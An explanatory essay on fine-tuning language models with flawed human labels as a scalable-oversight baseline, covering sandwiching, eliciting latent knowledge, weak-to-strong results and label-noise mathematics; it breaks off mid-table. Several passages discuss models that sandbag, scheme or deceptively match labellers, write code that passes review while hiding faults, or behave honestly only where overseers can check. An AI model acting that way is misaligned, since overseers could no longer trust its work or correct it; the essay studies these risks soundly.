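# Fine-tuning on noisy human labels as a baseline for scalable oversight

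## The baseline and the problem it is meant to solve

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot judge reliably, or can judge only at great expense. Developers steer today's language models largely by human judgement. People mark a model's outputs as good or bad, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of output they marked as good. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code, where human reviewers cannot tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

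The simplest response is to continue fine-tuning models pretrained on much of the internet on whatever flawed judgements people can supply, and to rely on them to generalise to the right answer anyway. The question is whether this is good enough to be the default, meaning what developers do unless they have a specific reason to do something else. Something close to it is probably the default already, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one of the more elaborate oversight protocols in production.

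### An example: marking medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer the public, and generated an answer to each with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Four practising physicians rated the accuracy of every answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no", which put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. An answer counted as low-accuracy if most of its ratings were "maybe" or "no", so it was not necessarily false. The researchers then showed 96 members of the public a selection of these answers mixed with answers by doctors, without naming the source, and asked whether each one was valid. The readers called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy answers and 81% of the doctors' answers.

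Suppose a developer wants a model that flags bad medical answers and has only these readers to supply the training data. If the same rates held across all 150 answers, the readers' verdicts would match the physicians' on about 59% (0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.13). Someone who marked every answer valid without reading it would match on 56%. The comparison is a bit unfair to the readers, since "valid" and "accurate" don't mean quite the same thing, and GPT-3 is long out of date. Still, Shekar and colleagues expect lay readers to have the same trouble with newer models' errors, and errors don't become easier to spot just because they are rarer.

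Fine-tuning on the readers' marks could still work because the model may already contain medical knowledge that they lack. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, pointed out that GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default, though, it continued a prompt roughly as a random internet user might. The developer's task is then elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has rather than teaching it something new. If fine-tuning on the readers' unreliable marks elicits the medical knowledge, the model could become better than the readers at catching bad answers. Fine-tuning might instead only teach the model to reproduce the marks, in which case it would judge answers about as well as a member of the public.

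Research answers pose the same problem, with less help available for judging them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), deals with tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a test of a model's honesty reveals about its behaviour after release, for which there is no equivalent of a panel of physicians.

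### The recipe

The baseline has four steps.

1. Pretraining. The developer trains a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an internet-scale collection. The network picks up facts and ways of reasoning in the process, and plenty of rubbish too: as Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, observe, such models have memorised medical research along with debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The result is a base model.
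2. Collecting judgements. People mark examples, and each mark is a label: "correct", "false", "answer A is better than answer B". A gold label is one that researchers take as the truth when they score results. In the medical example the physicians' ratings are the gold labels and the public's verdicts are the ordinary ones.
3. Fine-tuning. The developer continues training the base model on the labelled examples, adjusting its parameters so that its output matches the labels more closely. Yes-or-no labels produce a classifier, which gives the probability that an answer is correct. Comparisons produce a reward model, which gives every answer a score, higher for the kind of answer that the labellers preferred.
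4. Use. The classifier or reward model can serve as a judge, for instance to filter answers before a patient reads them. Or its scores can train another model to write answers that score well.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method behind chat assistants, works by training another model on the scores. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes RLHF as the easy case of oversight, which works reasonably well where people can still recognise a good answer.

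The baseline fine-tunes a model on human labels for tasks where people often cannot recognise a good answer. It uses the labels as they are, without giving labellers an assistant, filtering out doubtful labels or changing the training objective. Burns and colleagues call it naive finetuning. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, called it the "RLHF YOLO" story, in which developers gather the feedback and then "hope for the best" (Leike, 2024, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

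Fine-tuning trains the model to match each label in the same way, whether the label is right or wrong. So if the fine-tuned model answers correctly where its labellers were wrong, the cause must be what the model learned in pretraining and how readily fine-tuning elicits it.

### How labels go wrong

Ignorance is the obvious source of bad labels, as with the medical readers, but haste is another. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* also lists limited attention, personal preconceptions, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, discuss a bias specific to machines called automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Extra effort does not reliably correct this bias. Participants in one of their studies did online research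 to check answers from GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, and became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

Good presentation can also mislead people. The medical readers rated the low-accuracy AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers (4.48 against 3.97 on a five-point scale), which may partly explain why they accepted so many of the AI answers.

For training, the cause of an error matters less than its pattern. Suppose 1,000 medical answers are each labelled "correct" or "incorrect", and 200 of the labels are wrong. If the labellers know medicine but are tired and hit the wrong key one time in five, the errors are random, because they do not depend on the content of the answers. If the labellers never hit the wrong key but all believe that antibiotics cure colds, and 200 of the answers depend on that claim, the errors are systematic, because anyone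 who knows about the belief can predict from an answer whether its label will be wrong.

Both sets of labels are 80% accurate, but training on them favours different rules. With tired labellers, a model that always gave the medically correct verdict would agree with about 80% of the labels, and no other rule about the content of the answers would agree with more. With the believers in antibiotics, the correct verdict still agrees with 80% of the labels, but the rule "medically correct, except that antibiotics cure colds" agrees with all of them, so training that rewards agreement with the labels favours the false rule. Collecting more judgements helps only with the tired labellers. If five of them make mistakes independently, their majority verdict is correct about 94% of the time, while five believers make the same 200 mistakes as one.

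Real errors can be partly random and partly systematic. If a labeller gets the easy questions right and guesses at random on every hard one, we can predict where the errors will cluster but not their direction. Haste causes random slips, but it also causes systematic errors by making people rely on surface cues. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* notes that reward models often give more weight to an answer's length, or to its agreement with the user, than to factual correctness, and attributes much of this to unreliable annotators.

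### Two families of remedy

Remedies either improve the labels or improve what the model learns from poor ones. Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) explain this division most clearly in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They regard the two as separate approaches to the same problem and think researchers should freely combine them.

Improving the labels means strengthening the person who gives them. An AI assistant can point out flaws in an answer, two models can argue opposite sides before a human judge, or a procedure can break a hard question into pieces that a person can check. Most of these proposals rest on the hope that checking work is easier than producing it. Simpler options that need no AI include giving more weight to confident labellers and letting labellers discuss a case before they decide.

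Methods that improve what the model learns change the training and keep the labels as they are. Burns and colleagues, for example, added a term to the training objective that rewards confident predictions, so that the model can keep its own answer when it disagrees with a doubtful label. A scheme from Radhakrishnan and colleagues works on both the labels and the training. It lets a human rater ask the model for critiques of its own answers, then trains the reward model only on the comparisons where the rater felt sure.

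The baseline belongs to the family of methods that work on learning, but it relies on the model to generalise well from bad labels and does nothing to encourage this. It is the natural yardstick for other methods because any remedy requires extra resources, which are justified only if it beats the baseline. Usage varies on whether "scalable oversight" covers both families. Burns and colleagues reserve the term for improving the labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, include both because they see the underlying problem as the cost of good supervision. On that broader reading, the baseline is itself a candidate method. Mallen and Belrose also note that developers rarely have only bad labels to work with, and can often buy a few good ones to go with many cheap ones.

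Bowkis and colleagues reject direct training on human feedback for the tasks that worry them, because human approval of an answer does not indicate that the answer is correct. They would consider either training on easier tasks with reliable labels and relying on transfer to the hard ones, or using a protocol that improves the labels. Their premise seems right, but it establishes only that the labels are bad, which the baseline's defenders already grant. It leaves open how much of the labels' error a well-pretrained model learns, which experiments can address.

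### What "good enough" could mean

At minimum, the model should do better than its labellers. In the medical example, it would have to match the physicians' ratings more than 59% of the time. That would show the model had done something other than copy its labellers, which is scientifically interesting, but a model that matched the physicians only 65% of the time would be useless to a patient.

A stricter comparison is with the same model fine-tuned on gold labels. Leike (2023), in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, states the goal this way: to bring out what the model can do as if training on the truth had been possible. Burns and colleagues measure the distance with a quantity they call performance gap recovered (PGR):

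PGR = (accuracy after training on poor labels − accuracy of the labellers) / (accuracy after training on gold labels − accuracy of the labellers)

Suppose the labellers are 59% accurate, a model trained on gold labels is 85% accurate, and the baseline is 72% accurate. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then 13/26, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the baseline is no more accurate than the labellers, and 1 means it matches the model trained on gold labels. Because PGR is relative, it can make the baseline look better than it is. In this example, a PGR of 0.5 leaves 28% of the verdicts wrong. PGR is also based on average accuracy, so it would be the same if all the remaining errors concerned dangerous drug combinations.

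The most demanding standard is that people can safely rely on the model when nobody can check it. Bowman and colleagues speak of justified confidence, which requires good grounds for trusting the model as well as good answers. Bowkis and colleagues explain why the grounds matter. In most fields later experience exposes mistakes, but an over-optimistic verdict on an AI system's safety may be exposed only after the system has caused harm, so the method has to work the first time. A high accuracy score does not show that a model meets this standard, because someone had to be able to check the answers to compute the score.

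How well the baseline must perform depends on its use. Coming close to gold-label training would be plenty for sorting answers on a health forum where doctors make regular spot checks, but not enough for certifying a powerful system as safe.

### Testing without access to the truth

The baseline is meant for tasks where nobody has the right answers to score it against. To measure how well it does, researchers usually pick a task that the labellers cannot do but some other people can. Cotra proposed this design and called it "sandwiching". The model's ability lies between that of a less capable group of people and that of a more capable group, and the aim is to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. Her examples include getting people who cannot program to train a coding model, and people who barely know French to train a translator, each to the standard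 that expert feedback would have reached.

In the detailed version of the idea that Bowman and colleagues worked out, the non-experts may use the model in any way they like, but they get no help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. Only when the non-experts believe they have succeeded do the experts score the result, comparing it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. For the baseline, non-experts label a training set, and the researchers fine-tune a model on those labels. They then use expert labels on separate examples to measure the accuracy of the labellers and of the model. A second copy of the model, trained on expert labels, serves as the ceiling. The medical study has both experts and non-experts, but its researchers did not train a model on the readers' verdicts.

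The design works only if the layers differ clearly in ability. In a trial by Bowman and colleagues with specialised exam questions, one of the five non-experts scored 84% unaided while the others averaged 57%. The researchers excluded that person's results because someone who already knows the answers cannot stand in for someone who does not. Experimenters can also handicap people, as the same team did by allowing five minutes for questions about a story of about 5,000 words. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the design: non-experts guide a model in writing software requirements, and experts judge how closely the document matches what the user intended. A cheaper variant, the weak-to-strong experiment, replaces the non-experts with a small language model.

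Expert labels also have faults. The physicians who rated GPT-3's answers knew that GPT-3 had written them. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source of each answer rated AI answers below doctors' answers, while six others who did not know the source found no significant difference. Some of the 44% may therefore reflect a bias against AI, and a model could score lower for correctly disagreeing with those ratings.

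There is also a limit to how much hiring experts can help. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, stress that even the best experts know only one narrow area, and Leike expects that at some point there will be nobody left to hire who can give better labels. Cotra hoped that a technique that had worked for labellers at several levels of ability, in several fields, would keep working as models moved from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. This extrapolation is reasonable for small increases in ability.

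Researchers have proposed partial substitutes for the missing experts. Leike suggests planting a flaw in an answer, so that researchers know which of two versions is worse without knowing how good either is, though natural-looking flaws are hard to make. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that were solved after the model's training data ends. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest testing on fields that people can check and that resemble the ones they can't. For example, designing secure cryptography might stand in for AI safety research. They warn that a model working against its overseers could probably tell the two fields apart and do honest work only in the one that people can check.

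## The argument in principle: does the model learn the truth or the labeller's answer?

Defenders and critics of the baseline have much the same view of a pretrained model, but they disagree about what fine-tuning will elicit from it.

### Labels that only have to point

Burns and colleagues, the OpenAI group that included Leike, make the favourable argument. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the many concepts the model already represents is the one the developer wants.

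Picking out a rule the model already knows takes far less information than teaching it a new one. Suppose fine-tuning could easily get a base model to follow any of 1,000 rules for sorting medical answers. One rule is "medically correct", and the others are unrelated to the labels. Given 100 labels that are 80% accurate, the correct rule will match about 80 of them. An unrelated rule will match about 50, and even the best match among the other 999 will probably match fewer than 70. So 100 noisy labels are enough to find the correct rule. This calculation no longer holds if one of the other rules is "what these labellers would say", because that rule matches all 100 labels.

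The argument therefore also depends on the labellers' errors being harder to learn than the concept. Burns and colleagues found some support for this when they used small language models as labellers. Among the models trained on these labels, larger ones copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes, even though all were trained to match the labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so.

Pretraining prepares a model to predict people much better than it prepares it to predict the mistakes of a small language model. Burns and colleagues raise this as a problem of salience, meaning how readily a model picks up a concept from few examples or none. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so "what the labeller would say" may be highly salient to them, and imitation may be a bigger danger than the experiments suggest. They also worry that the abilities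 they tested were too easy to elicit. Questions much like the test questions had probably appeared in the pretraining text with human answers attached, whereas nobody will have written down the answers to questions beyond human ability.

### A reporter that predicts what people will believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made the opposing case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some series of actions are too complicated for people to follow, and a few would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in its internal state. The developer therefore trains a second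 part, the reporter, to read this internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". People supply the training answers after watching the video.

This training could produce two different reporters. The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal state and reports it. The human simulator uses the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would conclude, and reports that. The two give identical answers when people judge the situation correctly, so training doesn't favour either. When people are mistaken, the human simulator reproduces the mistake, and training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly.

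The method that Christiano and colleagues examine is more careful than the baseline because it trains only on questions that people can answer with confidence. Even then, a human simulator, which predicts the labeller's answer, fits the labels perfectly. The baseline drops that restriction and adds wrong labels, which the simulator fits better than a model that reports the truth.

With perfect labels, the outcome depends on the inductive bias of training, meaning its tendency to settle on some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The translator can use facts already in the predictor, which might favour it, but it has to handle the predictor's whole picture of the world, while the simulator only needs a model of how people reason. If the predictor's picture is vastly more complicated than ours, simulating a person could be simpler and faster. A good predictor will also already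 contain a model of human behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues think it almost inevitable that a reporter trained jointly with it would reuse that model. So the claim that pretraining makes concepts available for labels to pick out applies to the labeller as well as to the truth.

Proposed fixes tend to meet the same difficulty. *ELK prize results* discusses one later proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations consistent with the video. Its answers would vary as required without being any more truthful.

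Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to teach the honest reporter, a labelling error rate well below one in 10,000 would be low enough. If training took a billion examples, they would want an error rate of about one in a billion. They think such rates may be achievable with a training objective that penalises only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative, AI critics that warn people when to withhold judgement, and rechecking of the labels that influence the result most. The baseline includes none of these measures, and lay readers judging medical answers make mistakes far more often than these rates allow.

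These numbers come from a deliberately strict standard. The paper's goal is a training method with no conceivable counterexample, however unlikely. It also says that training on easy questions would, at first sight, plausibly produce an honest reporter. The paper therefore establishes that a good fit to the labels gives no assurance of truthfulness, but it does not predict that the baseline will fail. Any assurance would have to come from knowledge of the inductive bias, which nobody had in 2021.

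### Regular errors and the digit images

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI alignment, argues that human raters make errors regular enough to describe briefly and predict, so a model that learns their feedback perfectly learns the errors too. Christiano and colleagues cite an earlier version of this argument, in which Yudkowsky claims that for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best predictor of the labels will always involve a model of the person giving them.

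Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) presents this dispute as a dialogue between Doomimir, a pessimist, and Simplicia, who is more hopeful. Doomimir argues that raters will approve of things that merely look good, so training pushes an AI towards modelling the rating process. Simplicia finds this philosophically plausible but can't reconcile it with an experiment on images of handwritten digits. In that experiment, networks still learned well from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any single wrong one. Simplicia asks why biased human ratings wouldn't also cause only a small loss of performance.

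Critics in the comments under the dialogue replied that the proviso undermines the argument. Suppose labellers mark a handwritten 1 as a 7 in 20% of cases. A well-trained network will then give "7" a probability of about 20% on such images. Its top answer is still "1", and accuracy counts only the top answer, so the score hardly changes. If labellers make the mistake 60% of the time, the top answer becomes "7" and accuracy on 1s collapses. Yudkowsky is worried about the second kind of error, where people usually give the wrong label.

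A defender of the experiment answered that mislabelling a large minority of 1s as 7s is already a regular error that can be described briefly, yet it does little damage. The defender added that measured accuracy began to fall sooner than the critics' explanation implies, so something else was also affecting it.

Both sides were partly right, but the critics were right about the main issue. If all the labellers believe that antibiotics cure colds, they give the wrong label every time, and robustness to a minority of errors does not help. The defender was right that a regular error does little harm unless it outnumbers the correct labels among the cases that the network treats as alike. It is obvious which cases those are with ten digits, but not with medical answers. If the model groups claims about antibiotics with other medical claims, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones and may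 override them. If it treats antibiotics and colds as a separate topic, it learns the false belief. The digit experiment cannot show which of these a language model will do.

One critic then turned to the results of Burns and colleagues and read rough figures off their charts for language tasks. The small model that supplied the labels was right about 60% of the time. The larger model trained on those labels agreed with about 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. That makes the larger model wrong on 34% of all questions: 6% where it departed from a correct label (0.6 × 0.1) and 28% where it repeated a wrong one (0.4 × 0.7). The critic concluded that errors learned from the labels were already the main obstacle to better performance.

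Another commenter objected that the larger model can share a mistake with the smaller one without having learned it from the labels. Some questions are hard for both models, and the larger one would have got some of those wrong even with perfect labels. On a subset of the language tasks, the paper reports an average accuracy of 82% after fine-tuning on gold labels, which leaves 18% wrong. If the same error rate applied here, bad labels would account for the other 16 of the 34 percentage points of error. That is close to half, which is too much to dismiss but well below the critic's 28. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different charts and may not describe the same models.

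An appendix to the same paper tests Yudkowsky's mechanism better. Burns and colleagues wrote the small model's verdict into every question, so that the larger model could simply copy it. The share of the performance gap that the baseline recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, so the larger model did almost no better than its labeller. They also compared different kinds of error at the same overall accuracy. The trained model did much better than its labels when the errors were random, but barely improved on them when it could reproduce the labeller's errors exactly. Writing the verdict into the question is an extreme case, since nobody will do that in real training. But a model that predicts people very well would be able to work out much of the labeller's verdict for itself.

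### Why should a student ever beat its teacher?

Abram Demski (2025), in an essay also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, approaches the question from probability theory. In this framing, the trained model is a student that starts with many hypotheses about the labels and shifts belief towards whichever predicts them best. A strong student should be able to consider the hypothesis that the labels are whatever the teacher would say. Given enough labels, the student should come to believe that hypothesis and end up exactly as good as the teacher.

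A few systematically wrong labels could cancel a student's strong initial preference for the truth. Suppose the student starts out a million times more confident in "the labels are true" than in "the labels are the teacher's opinions", and that each hypothesis gives 99% probability to the label it predicts. Correct labels don't change the odds, since both hypotheses predict them equally well. Each systematically wrong label shifts the odds by a factor of 99 towards the teacher's opinions, so three of them nearly cancel the million-to-one advantage (99³ is about 970,000). Allowing for random mistakes by the teacher helps only a little. If the first hypothesis becomes "the labels are true, apart from 20% random slips" and a fifth of the labels are systematically wrong, the advantage lasts for about 28 labels.

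Yet students do beat their teachers in experiments, so some part of the argument must be wrong. Demski first questions whether the student can represent the teacher. Suppose a teacher is undecided between "this coin always lands heads" and "this coin always lands tails", and labels each flip with a separate guess. The labels will be a mix of heads and tails. A student who knows both of the teacher's hypotheses still can't predict this mix, because neither hypothesis describes a fair coin. Knowing everything the teacher knows is therefore not enough for exact imitation. Demski compares this with emulators of old games consoles, which need much more computing power than the original machines had.

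A second analogy is a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos, so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. In mathematical work on the problem, the more exact version of this idea is that the student improves on the teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making new ones in similar cases.

Both explanations depend on a limitation that a large enough student would not have. Demski therefore expects the advantage to disappear once the gap between student and teacher is wide enough. It should disappear sooner if the teacher's output was common in the student's pretraining data, because the student would then already have a model of the teacher. Demski is thinking of text generated by small models, but the point applies more strongly to human labellers, because human writing makes up most of a base model's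 training data. Demski also suspects that there is a ceiling. If fine-tuning works by steering the model towards the best behaviour it has seen, the result should be about as good as the best human work in the pretraining data. That would be good enough for marking medical answers, but not for judging research that no human can judge.

Demski proposes making each label count for less. A student might only double the odds of a claim when a label supports it, instead of treating the claim as settled. That alone would only slow the imitation, so the labels' total influence would also need a limit, with later labels counting for less and less. Demski admits that the formal details are unfinished. Stopping training early is a crude counterpart for the baseline, but choosing when to stop requires some reliable labels.

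### Eight premises behind better oversight

The baseline's failure would not show that another method succeeds. In September 2025 a commenter on an online forum set out eight premises that one alternative, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), would need. ICM is a form of unsupervised elicitation in which a model generates its own labels, chosen to fit together, and then trains on them without any human labels. In the premises, "good behaviour" means being helpful, honest and harmless.

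| | Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good behaviour is the most natural thing for a model to learn from reliable labels on easy tasks | Tests on new cases where good behaviour and its imitations come apart |
| 2 | Training on easy tasks alone does not produce good behaviour on hard ones | Experiments that train on easy examples and score on hard ones |
| 3 | Reliable labels for hard tasks cost too much | Prices, and the accuracy of experts |
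| 4 | Unreliable labels for hard tasks are affordable | Current labelling practice |
| 5 | Unreliable labels bring out most of the ability that reliable labels would | Experiments with weak models or real people as labellers, scored on gold labels |
| 6 | The most natural way to maximise unreliable labels is to exploit their flaws | Experiments that optimise against poor feedback, and the behaviour of deployed systems |
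| 7 | ICM brings out most or all of the ability that reliable labels would | Direct comparisons with gold-label training |
| 8 | ICM leads the model to learn the most natural behaviour | Tests like those for premise 1, applied to models trained with ICM |

Premises 5 and 6 matter most for the baseline. Its defenders hope for something close to premise 5 and its critics fear premise 6, but both premises could be true. For example, a coding model might become as skilled as one trained on perfect labels and use that skill to write programs that pass review but hide faults reviewers never look for. A high PGR on a fixed set of test questions would support premise 5 but give little evidence about premise 6, because such a test doesn't reward the model for seeking out the labellers' blind spots.

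Someone who wants to keep the baseline should therefore dispute premise 6. Disputing premise 2 would support a different method, training on easy tasks. The commenter thought premises 1 and 8 were the weakest, and they do seem to be, since both depend on what is "natural" for a model, which nobody can measure in advance. The argument for the baseline relies on a similar idea, that truth is more salient than the labeller's opinion.

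### Human approval as a target for research

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, with each generation producing the evidence that the next is safe to deploy. Some of this work is crisp, such as proving a theorem, and experts can agree on whether an answer is right. Much of it is fuzzy, with no clear criteria for success. Training on human feedback can still work on fuzzy tasks. Models have learned to write well, for instance, which Bowkis and colleagues attribute to people's ability to reliably recognise good writing. They do not expect the same success on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

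They give several reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to find than errors in human research. The first is optimisation pressure. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors and reviewers notice 90. Training on the reviewers' approval tends to remove errors like those 90 but not errors like the other 10, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss. Second, agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Third, some arguments about very advanced systems may be impossible for people to follow.

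Lastly, agents that share training data and parameters tend to make the same errors. If ten papers each support the safety of a new system, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million when their errors are independent. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues add that the volume of AI-written research will make such shared dependencies harder to spot.

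Of these problems, only optimisation pressure is specific to the baseline. Strange mistakes, incomprehensible arguments and shared assumptions would be problems for any method in which people judge the final evidence, even one with much better labels. Optimisation pressure does harm only if the model learns what reviewers approve of instead of what is correct, which is the point in dispute. The paper does not rebut the argument that noisy labels may elicit answers better than the labels, but it shows why a developer would be reckless to rely on that argument without testing it, since the failures would be ones that reviewers had already overlooked.

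### Models that are not trying to fail

Burns and colleagues assume that base models will be highly intelligent but lack long-term goals, and so will not be deceptively aligned (behaving well in training in order to gain influence later). They list this among several assumptions they do not think are necessarily valid. In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia asks to set deceptive alignment aside for the sake of argument. Doomimir objects that any capable system with goals of its own will produce whatever words serve them, so deceptive alignment isn't a rare special case that one can remove.

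Bowkis and colleagues also assume that their agents are not scheming. They argue that research could go badly wrong even without scheming, and that scheming would only make matters worse. The favourable argument depends much more on this assumption, because it requires that fine-tuning can bring out the model's knowledge. A model that recognised it was being trained and wanted to hide what it knew could match the labels, errors included, and to the developer this would look the same as ordinary labeller imitation. One participant in the exchange under Davis's dialogue, who was studying models built to perform poorly on purpose, expected the performance of at least some of them to rise and then fall as model size increased.

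## Mathematical results on learning from wrong labels

Mathematicians can work out exactly how wrong labels affect simplified learners. Their results explain why random errors are mostly harmless, when a learner reproduces systematic errors, and why a developer needs some correct labels to tell which has happened.

### Random errors

Take a task with yes-or-no labels, and let η be the probability that "yes" is the correct label for a given case. The most accurate rule says "yes" whenever η is above one half. Now suppose labellers flip each correct label with probability ρ, whatever the case is about. A recorded "yes" is either a true "yes" that nobody flipped or a true "no" that somebody did, so its probability is

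η̃ = (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η)

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½)

If ρ is below one half, then 1 − 2ρ is positive, so η̃ is above one half exactly when η is. The rule that best predicts the flipped labels therefore also best predicts the true ones. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) calls this property noise tolerance, meaning that the best classifier for the noisy labels predicts the true class as often as the best classifier for clean labels does.

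Random errors still increase the number of labels a learner needs, because they shrink the difference it has to detect to 1 − 2ρ times its original size, where ρ is the fraction of labels flipped. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels as it would without errors. That is about 2.8 times as many if labellers flip 20% of labels, and 25 times as many if they flip 40%.

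Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a more general result in which labellers flip "yes" and "no" at different rates. Write ρ₊ for the rate at which a true "yes" becomes "no" and ρ₋ for the reverse. As long as the two rates add up to less than one, the best rule for the noisy labels says "yes" when

η > (½ − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

The right-hand side is one half when the rates are equal, as before, but unequal rates move this threshold, sometimes far. The lay readers in the medical study rejected 5% of the high-accuracy answers and accepted 87% of the low-accuracy ones. If their mistakes depended only on which group an answer belonged to, the threshold would be −0.37/0.08, or about −4.6. Every probability is above that, so the best rule for predicting these readers calls every answer valid. That rule would match the physicians on 56% of answers,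 while the readers themselves matched them on 59%.

The labels in this example still contain enough information to do better. Readers approve 95% of the answers in one group and 87% in the other, so a rule that labels an answer valid only when more than 91% of readers would approve it separates the groups perfectly. Natarajan and colleagues show how to get such a rule by penalising the two kinds of mistake differently during training. But their theory assumes the flip rates are known, and a developer who changes the training objective this way is no longer using the baseline. Because the groups' approval rates differ by only eight percentage points, the method would also need many labels.

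### Errors that depend on the case

Real labellers find some cases much harder than others. Suppose they are right 95% of the time on 85% of cases, but 30% of the time on the other 15%, because they hold a popular misconception about those cases. Their labels are then 85.25% accurate overall (0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30).

A flexible learner with unlimited data will give each case its most common label. It gets all the ordinary cases right and all the hard ones wrong, so it scores 85%. This is slightly worse than the labellers, because some of them gave the right answer on hard cases and the learner followed the majority. If the same share of labels had been wrong at random, the learner would have scored 100%. Its PGR is about −0.02 with the labellers' errors and would be 1 with random errors.

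As with the digit images, the result depends on which cases the learner treats as alike. If it could not tell the hard cases apart, it would score 100% despite the misconception. So a learner that makes finer distinctions can do worse here, and a large pretrained model makes very fine distinctions.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, generalise this example. They use a quantity called relative signal strength to measure how much the noisy labels reveal about the truth in each case. For yes-or-no labels it is (η̃ − ½)/(η − ½), or zero if that ratio is negative. In the example it is 0.9 on ordinary cases and zero on hard ones. Let ε be the share of cases where the signal is too weak, here 15%. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method using only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 (here 7.5%) on yes-or-no tasks, however much data it has. Fitting the labels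 as if they were correct guarantees an excess error of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the data grow.

By this standard, ignoring the errors is close to the best a learner can do. Zhu and colleagues also got state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-N, a benchmark of images with human labelling mistakes, by fitting a simple linear classifier to the features of a pretrained image model and ignoring the label noise. The guarantee is probably the best mathematical support for the baseline, but it covers only the worst case and only methods that learn from the same noisy labels. A method that adds information, such as a few gold labels or an assistant that points out mistakes, can beat the bound.

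Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reached a similar conclusion under a milder assumption. They assume that, for every case, labellers are more likely to say "yes" when the answer is "yes" than when it is "no". The medical readers meet this condition (95% against 87%). Even so, the worst-case error has a floor proportional to the average rate of wrong labels, and no amount of data removes it. Im and Grigas conclude that learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

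The impossibility result concerns the worst case. For a given error rate, there is some pattern of errors that no method can overcome, but random errors at the same rate do no lasting damage. The guarantee for ordinary fitting is also loose, because it limits the extra error only to three times the highest combined flip rate and is uninformative once that rate passes one third.

### Giving the truth a head start

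Demski argued that systematically wrong labels can cancel even a strong initial preference for the truth. Demski's example also shows how long such a preference would last if labellers sometimes got the hard cases right.

Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses. The "truth" hypothesis treats the labels as correct apart from 15% random error. The "labeller" hypothesis predicts 95% correct labels on ordinary cases and 30% on hard ones. Measure evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Each label then supports the labeller hypothesis by the following amount on average:

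| Cases | Share | Average evidence per label, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.15) ≈ 0.073 |
| Hard | 15% | 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.85) + 0.70 × log₂(0.70/0.15) ≈ 1.105 |
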